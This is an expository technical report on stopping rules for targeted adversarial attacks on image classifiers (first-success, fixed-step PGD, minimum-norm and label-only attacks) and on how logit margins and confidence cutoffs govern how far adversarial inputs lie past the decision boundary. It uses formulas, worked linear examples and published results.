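# Stopping criteria for targeted adversarial attacks and the robustness of near-threshold adversarial inputs

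## What are targeted attacks, margins and near-threshold inputs?

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer for it. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong answer in advance. If the target for a picture of a cat is "dog", the attack fails if the model labels it "horse". Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed list, but adversarial examples are older than modern neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists work from 2004 on getting spam past linear filters. It credits two groups with independently finding in 2013 that an attacker can produce adversarial examples for neural networks by following gradients.

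In practice, a targeted attack is a search. The attacker starts from a clean input, then keeps changing it slightly and checking the model's output until a condition called the stopping rule is met.

### What the classifier computes and what the attacker changes

A classifier takes an input x, for a greyscale image a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits; Z_i(x) stands for the logit of class i. A function named softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

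p_i(x) = exp(Z_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(Z_j(x))

Researchers usually interpret p_i(x) as the probability, or confidence, that the model assigns to class i. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. This is also the class with the highest logit, because softmax preserves the order of the logits.

The difference between the altered input x′ and the clean input x is the perturbation, δ = x′ − x. An attacker wants it to be small, and its size can be measured in several ways. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the common measures, of which two matter most here. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many others change. The two can differ greatly for the same perturbation. If a colour image has 150,000 pixel values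 and the attacker shifts each by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, the L∞ norm is about 0.004 and the L2 norm is about 1.5. Carlini and Wagner fooled a large image classifier, Inception v3, with changes of this size, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Neither norm perfectly measures what a person would notice, and Carlini and Wagner take no position on which measure is best.

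A targeted attack is a search for a small perturbation δ such that the model labels x + δ as the target class t. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as success. One can think of an untargeted attack as running the targeted attack once for every wrong class and keeping the closest result, so targeted attacks need perturbations at least as large. Results also depend on how the experimenter picks t, so Carlini and Wagner report three figures: one for a random wrong class, one for the easiest and one for the hardest.

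Attackers also differ in what they can see. White-box attackers know the model's parameters and can compute gradients, while black-box attackers can only submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST distinguishes black-box attacks where the output includes confidence scores from the more restrictive case where it is only a label. An attacker who sees only labels can tell when the label has changed, but has no measure of the margin to use in deciding when to stop. With probabilities, the attacker can calculate the difference between any two logits, because the softmax denominator cancels: log p_t − log p_i = Z_t − Z_i.

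### The logit margin

That gap, taken against the strongest rival, is the logit margin:

m(x) = Z_t(x) − max over i≠t of Z_i(x)

The margin m is negative while another class leads and positive once the attack has succeeded. The points where m is zero form the decision boundary of the target class. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses the same expression for the correct class instead, so a positive margin there means the model classifies the input correctly. Readers therefore have to check which class a paper's margin refers to.

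A near-threshold input is an adversarial input that barely meets the condition for success. If the condition is only that the label changes, the threshold is the decision boundary, and the input's margin is just above zero.

The margin measures a difference between outputs. The distance from the input to the boundary is a different quantity, measured in pixel values, although many authors call both the "margin". Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* that a deep network's exact output margin is easy to compute, while computing the exact distance in input space is intractable.

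### From margin to distance

For a linear model the distance is easy. Let the margin be m(x) = w·x + b, where w is a fixed vector of weights. Adding δ to the input changes the margin by w·δ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this change is at most ‖w‖₂ ‖δ‖₂. To bring the margin from m(x) to zero the attacker therefore needs a perturbation of length at least |m(x)| / ‖w‖₂. A step straight along w achieves this minimum, so the bound is the distance:

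distance to the boundary = |m(x)| / ‖w‖₂

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) states this as a lemma, along with the step that reaches the boundary, δ = −(m(x) / ‖w‖₂²) w.

A neural network is not linear, but over a short enough step it behaves nearly as if it were. Replace w with the gradient of the margin at x, written ∇m(x), which gives the direction in which the margin rises fastest:

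m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x)·δ, so distance ≈ |m(x)| / ‖∇m(x)‖₂

The gradient norm is the number of logit units the margin gains per unit of movement in the best direction. Elsayed and colleagues also give the formula for other norms. For L∞ distance, the divisor becomes the L1 norm of the gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its entries), because the attacker can move every pixel by the full allowance in whichever direction helps.

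A margin alone is a poor measure of distance to the decision boundary because it depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit in the model doubles both the margin and its gradient without moving the boundary, so dividing the margin by the gradient's norm removes the effect of scale.

With more than two classes, the ratio |m| / ‖∇m‖ can misstate the distance to the boundary of the target class's region, even for linear models, because it involves only the rival class with the highest logit. In a linear model, the region has one flat face for each rival. An input enters the region only when the target's logit exceeds every rival's, so the ratio can understate how far a clean input has to travel. An adversarial input leaves the region as soon as any one rival catches up. This can be a rival with a lower logit if its gap to the target closes faster, so the ratio can overstate how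 deep inside the region the input lies. Both errors make the attack look stronger than it is. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) estimates the distance out of a region by computing the ratio for every rival class and taking the smallest.

Curvature makes the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary inexact. *Neural Expansion* (2026) derives the distance along a chosen direction with this error included. The numerator becomes the gap between the two logits plus the difference between their remainders, where a remainder is the part of a logit that the linear approximation leaves out. In a smooth model, the remainder shrinks with the square of the step, so the linear estimate is most accurate for points already close to the boundary, including near-threshold inputs, provided the gradient is taken at that input and not at the clean one.

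*Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) directly tests the linear formula on trained ReLU networks, a standard type built from piecewise linear units. Starting from 200 test points, it follows the network's output along the gradient and compares where the output crosses zero with where the formula predicts it will. The prediction was typically accurate even for a network with 938 parameters, and it improved with size, up to 6.4 million parameters. However, the inputs had only ten dimensions, far fewer than a photograph has.

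In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of decision boundaries on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the clean image in some directions and away from it in others. The stretches of boundary between a test image and an adversarial example curved more than those between two test images. Adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels) made both kinds flatter, and the training method mattered more than the architecture or the accuracy. This suggests that the linear estimate is more trustworthy for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones, but doesn't establish it, because the formula also requires the margin to rise at a steady rate on the way to the boundary.

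Far from the decision boundary, gradients can be too small to use. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that in networks trained long past their best test performance, the gradient of the training loss at such points was often vanishingly small, and many values were computed as zero. The softmax in the loss flattens out when one class dominates, so using logits instead avoids part of the problem, though perhaps not all of it.

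Guaranteeing that a label won't change, rather than estimating how far an input is from a change, requires an upper bound on the slope instead of the local slope. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, then no perturbation shorter than m/L can change the label of an input with margin m. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, proves this result and notes that an upper bound on the slope over the whole input space is easy to state but often much too loose to be useful.

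Xu and colleagues warn that an input with a larger margin need not be further from the boundary than one with a smaller margin. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested how well the two rankings agree in adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using an attack to estimate the boundary distance of each of 10,000 clean test images. In most models the rankings agreed well, with rank correlations of up to 0.86. The two exceptions were both trained with methods designed to enlarge the distance in input space, one of them the method of Xu and colleagues. Such methods act on the distance directly, which may be why the logits tracked it less closely. These results are for clean inputs in robustly trained models, so they don't justify using an adversarial input's margin to infer how far it lies past the boundary in an ordinary network.

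### A linear example

Suppose a two-class model has a linear margin whose gradient has L2 norm 4, as it would with sixteen input pixels each weighted +1 or −1. The clean input has margin −2, so the model gives it the non-target label.

The boundary is 2/4 = 0.5 away. An attacker who moves the input by 0.51 straight along the gradient ends with a margin of −2 + 4 × 0.51 = 0.04. With two classes the softmax reduces to p_t = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), which gives the target class a probability of 0.51. (That the distance moved and the probability are both 0.51 is an accident of the numbers. The distance itself is realistic: Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen their final perturbation by 2 per cent to make sure of crossing, and 0.5 lengthened by 2 per cent is 0.51.)

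The attack has succeeded, and the input lies 0.01 past the boundary. A disturbance of just over 0.01 straight back toward the boundary undoes the attack. Disturbances of the same length in other directions reduce the margin less. A disturbance of length d at an angle θ to the gradient changes the margin by 4d·cos θ, so one at right angles to the gradient doesn't change it.

The attacker could also have continued to 0.6 or 1.0, and each of these inputs would have had the target label at the time of the attack. The stopping rule determines which input the attacker ends up with, and so how much that input can later be disturbed before it loses the label.

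### Robust models and surviving inputs

The example contains two distances, 0.5 and 0.01, and researchers use the word "robust" in connection with both.

In the first use, robustness is a property of the model, and we call it model robustness. Carlini and Wagner define it as a measure of how easy it is to find adversarial examples close to the original input. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the property of resisting misclassification of adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues quantify a classifier's robustness at a point as the length of the smallest perturbation that changes its label there. For the linear model at the clean input, this length is 0.5.

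In the second use, robustness is a property of the adversarial input. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) ranks attack methods by how "robust to transformations" their adversarial examples are, and *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) lists "robustness to compression" among the properties of an effective attack. NIST's taxonomy uses the word both ways, for robust classifiers and for perturbations robust enough to survive real-world distortions. In this report, "survival" refers to this second property, meaning that the adversarial input keeps its target label after the input or the model changes.

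The definition of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applied to the adversarial input instead of the clean one, gives the distance past the boundary, which is 0.01 in the example. This distance describes the worst possible disturbance of the input, but whether the input stays adversarial depends on the disturbances that actually occur, and sometimes on changes to the model rather than to the input.

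Papers also count survival differently. In *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018), an input survives a transformation if it still gets the target label. The usual alternative is the destruction rate, introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, which is the share of successful adversarial inputs that stop working after a transformation. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) counts an input as destroyed when the model no longer misclassifies it. If compression changes the label of a cat image from "dog" to "horse", the attack still works by this second count because the label is wrong, even though the attacker wanted "dog". Panebianco and colleagues counted an input as having survived compression if it lost less than 0.05 in confidence, which is stricter still, since an input can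 lose more than that and keep its label.

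## How does an attack decide when to stop?

In the linear example, the attacker could have stopped at a distance of 0.51, 0.6 or 1.0 from the clean input. Attack programs make this choice with a fixed rule, and the right rule depends on the purpose of the attack. A researcher measuring the distance to the decision boundary needs the shortest perturbation that works, so the search should end at the boundary. Somebody testing whether a model withstands changes up to a given size only needs to know whether any change within that size succeeds, however far past the boundary it goes.

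An attack produces a sequence of inputs, called iterates, each made by changing the previous one. The stopping rule determines how many iterates the attack computes. The choice of which iterate to return is separate and can matter just as much.

### Stopping at the first success

The simplest rule is to check the label after every step and stop as soon as it is the target:

```
repeat:
    change the input slightly in favour of the target class
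    if the model gives the target label: return the input
    if the step limit is reached: report failure
```

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced an attack of this kind, now known as JSMA (Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack). The attack changes images of handwritten digits two pixels at a time. At each step it computes how every pixel affects the probability of each class, picks the pair that best raises the target class's probability while lowering the others, and changes both pixels by a fixed amount. It stops when the model gives the target label, the attack reaches its step limit, or there are no pixels left to change.

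In one experiment, Papernot and colleagues set the fixed amount to the full range from black to white, so the last step alone can have an L2 length of up to √2, or about 1.41. When Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest L2 change that would make a digit classifier output a randomly chosen target class, the entire perturbation averaged 1.76. JSMA can therefore end well past the boundary even though it stops at the first success.

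DeepFool moves the input by the full estimated distance to the nearest decision boundary, then repeats from the new point until the label changes. Because each step covers only the estimated distance, the input can converge to the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the final perturbation by 2 per cent. An input that had converged to the boundary ends up past it by at most 2 per cent of the perturbation's length, so images that needed a longer perturbation tend to end up further past it. DeepFool is untargeted, so it stops at the first wrong label it reaches.

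The size of a perturbation is a poor guide to how far past the boundary it goes. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack are both designed to end near a boundary, but on CIFAR-10 DeepFool's greedy steps reached it about five times as far from the clean image. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison, DeepFool's perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.85, against 0.17 for the Carlini-Wagner attack aimed at the easiest class.

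### How step size causes overshoot

An attack with fixed steps has little control over where it first lands past the boundary. Take the linear model again, with sixteen pixels weighted +1 or −1 and a starting margin of −2. The iterative gradient sign method moves every pixel by an amount α in whichever direction favours the target, so each step raises the margin by 16α. Here are four runs that all stop at the first success:

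| Step size α | Steps taken | Final margin | L2 distance past the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.065 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.03 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 13 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Every run uses the same model, clean input and stopping rule, but the deepest result lies fifteen times as far past the boundary as the shallowest. The maximum overshoot is the gain from a single step, so smaller steps lower it. A large step can still land just past the boundary by chance, as it does at 0.065.

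Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *PGD-Imp*, varied the stopping rule and the step size in attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They allowed each pixel value to change by at most two of the 256 levels in an 8-bit image. When the attack ran all 100 steps, the average L2 length of the perturbation was 2.44. Stopping at the first success reduced it to 1.60, and also using smaller steps that grow over the run reduced it to 0.86. The success rate stayed at 99.9 per cent or higher. With the smaller steps, the attack took an average of 56 steps to succeed instead of 10.

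These lengths measure the whole perturbation, so they don't show directly how much of the reduction came from less overshoot. The smaller steps reduced the length to 1.75 even without an early stop, which suggests that part of the reduction came from a better path to the boundary.

Li and colleagues also test a rounded copy of the image. Their steps are often much smaller than one pixel level, so the attack adds them up at full precision, rounds the result to whole levels, and stops if the rounded image succeeds. An attack that checks only the unrounded input can stop at an image that fails once it is saved as an ordinary image file.

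### Running a fixed number of steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard fixed-budget attack. It works like the iterative gradient sign method, with a limit ε on how far any pixel may move from its clean value. For a targeted attack, each step is

δ ← P(δ − α · sign(∇ loss(x + δ, t)))

where the loss is usually −log p_t, and P moves any entry of δ outside the range from −ε to ε back to the nearest end of it. The attack repeats this T times.

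Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that the PGD code in three common libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) doesn't check for success between steps, so it always runs all T steps. The usual recommendation is 1,000 steps or more, and most of these can come after the attack has succeeded. On an undefended ResNet-50, Doldo and colleagues found that PGD needed a median of three steps to produce a wrong label.

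Steps taken after the attack succeeds tend to push the input deeper into the target region, because the loss −log p_t keeps falling past the boundary as the target's probability rises. In the linear example with ε = 0.25, PGD ends with every pixel moved by the full 0.25, and the margin is −2 + 16 × 0.25 = 2. Given enough steps, this depth depends on the budget ε and not on the step size.

The final margin is harder to predict in a real network because the best direction changes as the input moves, and fixed steps can bounce between several points on the edge of the allowed range. PGD usually produces inputs well past the boundary when ε is much larger than the smallest successful perturbation. If that perturbation is almost as large as ε, even 1,000 steps can only produce a near-threshold input.

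Adding a success check to PGD gives a shallower result, but not necessarily a very shallow one. The ResNet-50 test used a step size of 1/255, so a step that changes every value of a colour image has an L2 length of about 1.5. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted L2 attack fooled a different network, Inception v3, using perturbations with an average L2 length of 0.32. A single PGD step can therefore be several times longer than the entire perturbation found by an attack designed to minimise it.

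The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in a single step and then stops. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with DeepFool, using the smallest ε that fooled each classifier on 90 per cent of images. On the image classifier GoogLeNet, its perturbations averaged 4.7 per cent of the length of the image vector, against 0.19 per cent for DeepFool. Part of this gap comes from the direction of the step, since moving every pixel equally is inefficient in L2 terms. The rest presumably comes from using one ε for every image, because an ε large enough for the difficult images moves the easy ones far past the boundary.

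A fixed-budget attack can also serve as a minimum-norm attack if the attacker repeats it with different budgets. Carlini and Wagner did this with iterative gradient sign, keeping the smallest budget that succeeded. On CIFAR-10 with random target classes, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.014, close to the 0.013 for their own L∞ attack.

### Searching for the smallest successful change

Minimum-norm attacks continue after the first success and try to shrink the perturbation. This is difficult because the optimiser has to balance keeping the perturbation small against getting the target label.

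Carlini and Wagner combine the two in one quantity to minimise:

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(−m(x + δ), −κ)

Here m is the logit margin, c is a positive constant that weights the second term, and κ is the margin the attacker requests. With κ = 0, the second term is positive while the attack is failing and zero once it has succeeded. The optimiser can then reduce only the length of the perturbation, which moves the input back towards the boundary.

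In the linear example, c determines whether the attack reaches the boundary. When the input has moved a distance s along the gradient, its margin is −2 + 4s. Before the boundary, the attack minimises s² + c(2 − 4s), which is smallest at s = 2c. The boundary is at s = 0.5, so if c is below 0.25, the optimiser stops before reaching it and the attack fails. If c is 0.25 or more, the minimum is exactly on the boundary.

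In the linear model, any large enough c works. In a neural network, a large c makes the early steps move in whatever direction raises the margin fastest, almost regardless of distance, and the search can settle at a boundary point further from the clean input than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tested this on digit images. The attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the larger values produced longer perturbations. They therefore look for the smallest c that works. In 70 per cent of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5 per cent of the best one found with any c, and in 98 per cent of cases it was within 30 per cent.

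The attack finds c by binary search, trying a larger value after a failure and a smaller one after a success. In their comparison of objective functions, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image. This was usually more than necessary, since 1,000 steps typically brought a round close to its final value.

Their L∞ attack has a different outer loop. It caps the change to any pixel and penalises changes above the cap. Whenever the attack succeeds with every change below the cap, it lowers the cap by 10 per cent, and the search ends when it can't meet the new cap. Their attack that minimises the number of changed pixels repeatedly freezes the pixel that contributes least, and ends when the remaining pixels are too few to produce the target label. Both searches end with a failure, so the input to keep is the last one that succeeded.

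Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best c for digit images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, which is why the search for it takes so long. Their attack, DDN, does away with c and controls the length of the perturbation directly:

```
repeat K times:
    compute a gradient step towards the target class
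    if the current input has the target label: ε ← (1 − γ)ε
    otherwise: ε ← (1 + γ)ε
    take the step, then rescale the perturbation to length ε
return the successful input with the smallest perturbation
```

Once the direction has settled, DDN crosses the boundary back and forth. Suppose γ is 0.05 and the boundary is 0.5 away, as in the linear example. A success that follows a failure then has a length of at most 0.525 and a margin of at most 0.1. A decrease followed by an increase multiplies the length by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so each success is slightly closer to the boundary than the last. If the attack continues until this pair of steps ends short of the boundary, the closest success is at most about 0.00125 past it, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.005.

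Rony and colleagues report that their attack finds perturbations about as small as Carlini and Wagner's in roughly a hundredth of the iterations. Their untargeted attack took less than 10 minutes on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, compared with more than 35 hours for the Carlini and Wagner attack.

FMN, from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), uses a similar loop and extends it to other norms. As *HO-FMN* (2024) describes it, the limit on the perturbation starts at infinity, so the attack can search freely until it finds an adversarial input. The limit then shrinks while the input stays adversarial, and between reductions the attack takes gradient steps towards the adversarial region. The step size also falls along a cosine curve during the run, which should make the final crossings of the decision boundary finer. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks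 with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) keeps the rule for shrinking the limit and tunes the loss function, optimiser and step-size schedule. FMN found consistently smaller perturbations than competing attacks when measured by the number of changed pixels (L0) or the sum of absolute changes (L1), and matched them for L2 and L∞.

Two other attacks use the local slope of the boundary to shorten the perturbation. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), by Croce and Hein, steps towards the linearised boundary as DeepFool does, but biases each step towards the clean input. After a success it moves part of the way back to the clean input, and finishes with a short search along the line between the clean input and the best result. MarginAttack, by Zhang and colleagues, alternates between moving the input back to the boundary and sliding it along the boundary towards the clean input. Both attacks are designed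 to return inputs with margins close to zero.

### Following the boundary with labels alone

The Boundary Attack, by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, needs only the model's labels. A targeted attack starts from an image that the model already assigns to the target class, such as a photograph of a dog, and moves it towards the clean image, such as a photograph of a cat. Each step proposes a small random move that keeps the distance to the clean image the same, followed by a small move towards the clean image. The attack accepts the proposal only if the label is still "dog".

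The attack adjusts both step sizes according to how many proposals succeed. It stops when the steps towards the clean image become negligible or when it reaches its query limit, which can take many thousands of queries.

Every input the Boundary Attack accepts has the target label, so an attacker who runs out of queries still has a successful input. That input is typically near the boundary but further from the clean image than it would have been with more queries. By contrast, a gradient attack that stops too early usually produces no successful input.

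### Requiring a set confidence

An attacker who wants to avoid near-threshold inputs can require more than a label change. The attacker can continue until the target class's probability reaches a chosen value, such as 0.9, or set κ, the required logit margin in the Carlini and Wagner attack, above zero.

The probability works as a check but is difficult to optimise directly. Carlini and Wagner tried replacing the margin with an objective that reaches zero when the target's probability is 0.5. For random target classes on digit images, this objective found an adversarial input in 55 per cent of cases, while the logit margin succeeded every time with the same optimisation method. Near the clean image, the probability hardly responds to small changes, so the objective's weight c had to be about a million on average for the attack to move at all. Closer to the boundary, the probability becomes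 far more sensitive, and the same c makes the objective outweigh the distance term. An attacker can avoid this problem by optimising the logits and using the probability only to decide when to stop.

### Stopping when further steps can't help

A failing attack also has to stop at some point. With a fixed number of steps, an attack can use most of its computation on images for which it will never succeed. Doldo and colleagues found that these failures can often be detected early, because PGD starts repeating itself.

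PGD computes each step only from the current perturbation, so if the perturbation at step 40 is identical to the one at step 38, it gets the same gradient and takes the same step. It then alternates between the perturbations from steps 38 and 39 forever. The attack has already checked the labels at both steps and found that neither input succeeds, so it can't succeed later.

This argument holds only if the step size is constant and the model always gives the same output for the same input. It does not apply to attacks with momentum, where each step depends partly on earlier ones, so two runs can pass through the same point and continue differently.

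The repetition usually happens at the edge of the allowed range. The gradient points towards a better input outside the range, each step goes too far to one side, and the limit ε brings the input back. The input then alternates between two points, or sometimes cycles through four or more. To detect this, Doldo and colleagues store a short numerical fingerprint of every perturbation and stop when one recurs.

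They tested the method in untargeted L∞ attacks on 12 models trained to resist adversarial examples, with a limit of 1,000 steps per image. Cycle detection reduced total steps by between 1.7 and 96 per cent without changing any model's measured robust accuracy, the share of images on which the attack failed to change a correct label. The reduction was about 90 per cent on four of the five ImageNet models and 42 per cent on the fifth. Two of the CIFAR-100 models rarely entered a cycle within 1,000 steps, so their step counts fell by less than 2 per cent and the extra bookkeeping made the attack slightly slower.

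The step totals imply that the version of PGD used for comparison already stopped at the first success, so these reductions come from cycle detection alone. For ConvNeXt-L, an ImageNet model, that version took 29.1 million steps, and cycle detection lowered the total to 2.7 million. Running all 1,000 steps on every correctly classified image, as the libraries do, would have taken about 38.7 million.

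Cycle detection does not affect the depth of successful inputs, because it ends only failed searches. Successful searches ended at the first wrong label, after a median of two or three steps in each of the 12 models. Attackers can also restart from a random point when they detect a cycle, which makes better use of a fixed number of steps.

A limit on queries is a cruder way to end a search, but it works for any attack. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a limited number of queries among several minimum-norm attacks. They count each forward or backward pass through the model as one query, so a gradient step uses about two. Their method repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack most improves the combined result per additional query, measured on a set of models. Each attack could receive up to 1,000 queries, but some received only 100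 to 200 because further optimisation rarely made their perturbations smaller.

The combined L2 attack used 4,000 queries in total and matched or outperformed AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, on 12 of 13 defended models. AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. However, Scionis and colleagues count any wrong label as a success even when an attack aims at a particular class, so their results don't show how many queries it takes to obtain a chosen label.

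### Which iterate does the attack return?

Two attacks can compute the same iterates but return different inputs. Suppose an attack on the linear model produces five iterates along the gradient, at distances 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.51 and 0.49 from the clean input. Their margins are −0.08, 0.20, 0.48, 0.04 and −0.04.

The first successful iterate has a margin of 0.20. The next iterate is the best by margin, at 0.48. The closest successful iterate, which a minimum-norm attack would return, has a margin of only 0.04. The last iterate doesn't have the target label, so code that returns the final input without checking would count this run as a failure despite its three successful iterates.

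DDN is designed to move back and forth across the decision boundary, so its last iterate is often a failed one. PGD has this problem less often when the perturbation budget is large, because its later steps usually push the input deeper into the target class. An attacker who needs the input to stay adversarial after small changes can run PGD for its full number of steps and keep the successful iterate with the highest margin, which takes no extra computation beyond recording that iterate.

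The table below applies when each attack returns its usual iterate. First-success attacks return the first successful iterate, PGD returns the last iterate, and minimum-norm attacks return the successful iterate closest to the original input.

| Stopping rule | Purpose | Cost | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First success (JSMA, DeepFool, early-stopped gradient sign) | Get the desired label quickly | Often a few steps, more with finer steps | Above zero, by up to the gain from the last step |
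| Fixed number of steps (PGD) | Test a model within a set size of change | All T steps, often 1,000 | Often large, limited by the budget ε |
| Smallest successful change (Carlini and Wagner with κ = 0, DDN, FAB, FMN, MarginAttack) | Measure the distance to the boundary | From about 100 steps to 200,000 | Close to zero |
| Label-only boundary walk (Boundary Attack) | Attack a model that reveals only labels | Up to many thousands of queries | Usually close to zero, but the attacker can't measure it |
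| Required confidence (probability threshold, or κ above zero) | Leave a chosen margin | More steps or a larger change than a label change needs | At least the requested value, if the attack checks it before stopping |
| No further progress (PGD with cycle detection) | Abandon a search that can't succeed | 1.7 to 96 per cent fewer steps than PGD that stops at first success | None, because the search found no adversarial input |

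## What margin does a fixed confidence cutoff guarantee?

An attacker can set a confidence cutoff as a probability or as a logit margin. In a two-class model, each probability corresponds to exactly one margin, so the attack stops at the same point either way. With more classes, a single probability can correspond to a range of margins, and with a thousand classes that range is wide.

### From probability to margin

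Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(Z_t) gives

p_t = 1 / (1 + Σ_{i≠t} exp(−(Z_t − Z_i)))

which rearranges to

(1 − p_t) / p_t = Σ_{i≠t} exp(−(Z_t − Z_i))

The sum has one term for each of the K − 1 rival classes. The strongest rival has the smallest gap to the target, and this gap is the margin m, so its term exp(−m) is the largest. The whole sum is therefore at least exp(−m) and at most (K − 1) exp(−m). Taking logarithms, and writing p for p_t:

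log(p / (1 − p)) ≤ m ≤ log(p(K − 1) / (1 − p))

The margin is smallest when a single rival class holds all the remaining probability, and largest when the rivals share it equally. With two classes there is only one rival, so the smallest and largest margins are the same.

| Target probability | Margin, 2 classes | Margin, 10 classes | Margin, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 2.20 | 0 to 6.91 |
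| 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.20 to 4.39 | 2.20 to 9.10 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.94 to 5.14 | 2.94 to 9.85 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.60 to 6.79 | 4.60 to 11.50 |

A cutoff of 0.9 guarantees a logit margin of at least 2.20, regardless of the number of classes. How far the margin exceeds 2.20 depends on how the remaining 0.1 of probability is divided among the other classes.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the ten logits of a made-up input after a successful targeted attack. The target's logit is 4.5 and the next highest is 2.8, so the margin is 1.7. The target's softmax probability is 0.75, which alone implies only that the margin is between 1.10 and 3.30.

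A fixed margin also leaves the target probability uncertain. An attack on a 1,000-class model that stops at a margin of 2.2 can end with a target probability as high as 0.90, or as low as 0.009 if the other 999 classes are equally likely. Attackers who can read all the probabilities don't need the bounds, because they can calculate the exact margin.

### Winning with less than half the probability

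If the target class's probability is above 0.5, the other classes' probabilities total less than 0.5, so the target is the top prediction. At exactly 0.5, another class could tie with it. With two classes, a probability above 0.5 is also necessary. With more classes, the target only needs a higher probability than each other class, and in a 1,000-class model a probability just over 0.001 could be enough.

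*Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation* (Labib, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) shows a photograph of a goose that DeepFool has altered so that the model classifies it as an albatross. The model gives "albatross" 48.57 per cent and "goose" 48.51 per cent. The margin is log(0.4857 / 0.4851), or about 0.001, so the input is near-threshold even by the standards of minimum-norm attacks.

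Labib and colleagues wanted to avoid results like this, and their attack, Enhanced Targeted DeepFool, adds a probability cutoff. It repeats DeepFool's step towards one chosen class until the model gives the target label and the target's probability reaches a set minimum. The default minimum is 0.95, with a limit of 100 steps. They tried several cutoffs on ImageNet photographs, measuring the perturbation's L2 length as a percentage of the largest possible:

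| Minimum probability | Mean probability reached | Perturbation | Mean steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 1.44% | 23 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 1.55% | 24 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 1.73% | 26 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 2.03% | 29 | 0.98 |

Without a cutoff, 99 per cent of the attacks succeeded, with a mean target-label probability of 0.35, so the target label must have had a probability below 0.5 on many of the inputs. An attack that required 0.5 would not have stopped at these inputs. On three smaller datasets (skin lesions, satellite images and traffic signs), with 7 to 43 classes, the mean without a cutoff was between 0.53 and 0.65.

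A cutoff of 0.9 made the perturbation 41 per cent longer than it was with no cutoff, although Labib and colleagues call the increase negligible. The increase is hard to see, since their measure of visual similarity stayed at 0.99.

The mean probabilities are all above the cutoffs, and one likely reason is the attack's step rule. Each step is as long as the estimated distance to the boundary between the original and target classes. Before the input crosses the boundary, a step closes the gap between the two classes' logits. After it crosses, a step moves it farther from the boundary by the estimated distance, which doubles the gap in a linear model. The last step can therefore carry the input well past the cutoff.

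The attack also considers only the original class as a rival to the target, although another class may be the strongest rival. When Labib and colleagues made the model classify the goose image as a mongoose with 95.10 per cent confidence, the probability of "goose" fell to 0.00 per cent. Other classes held nearly all of the remaining 4.9 per cent, and the most probable of them determined the margin.

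### The linear example with a cutoff

The linear model from the earlier sections has two classes and a margin gradient of L2 norm 4. The clean input has margin −2, so it is 0.5 from the decision boundary, and an attack that only had to reach the target label could stop after moving it 0.51.

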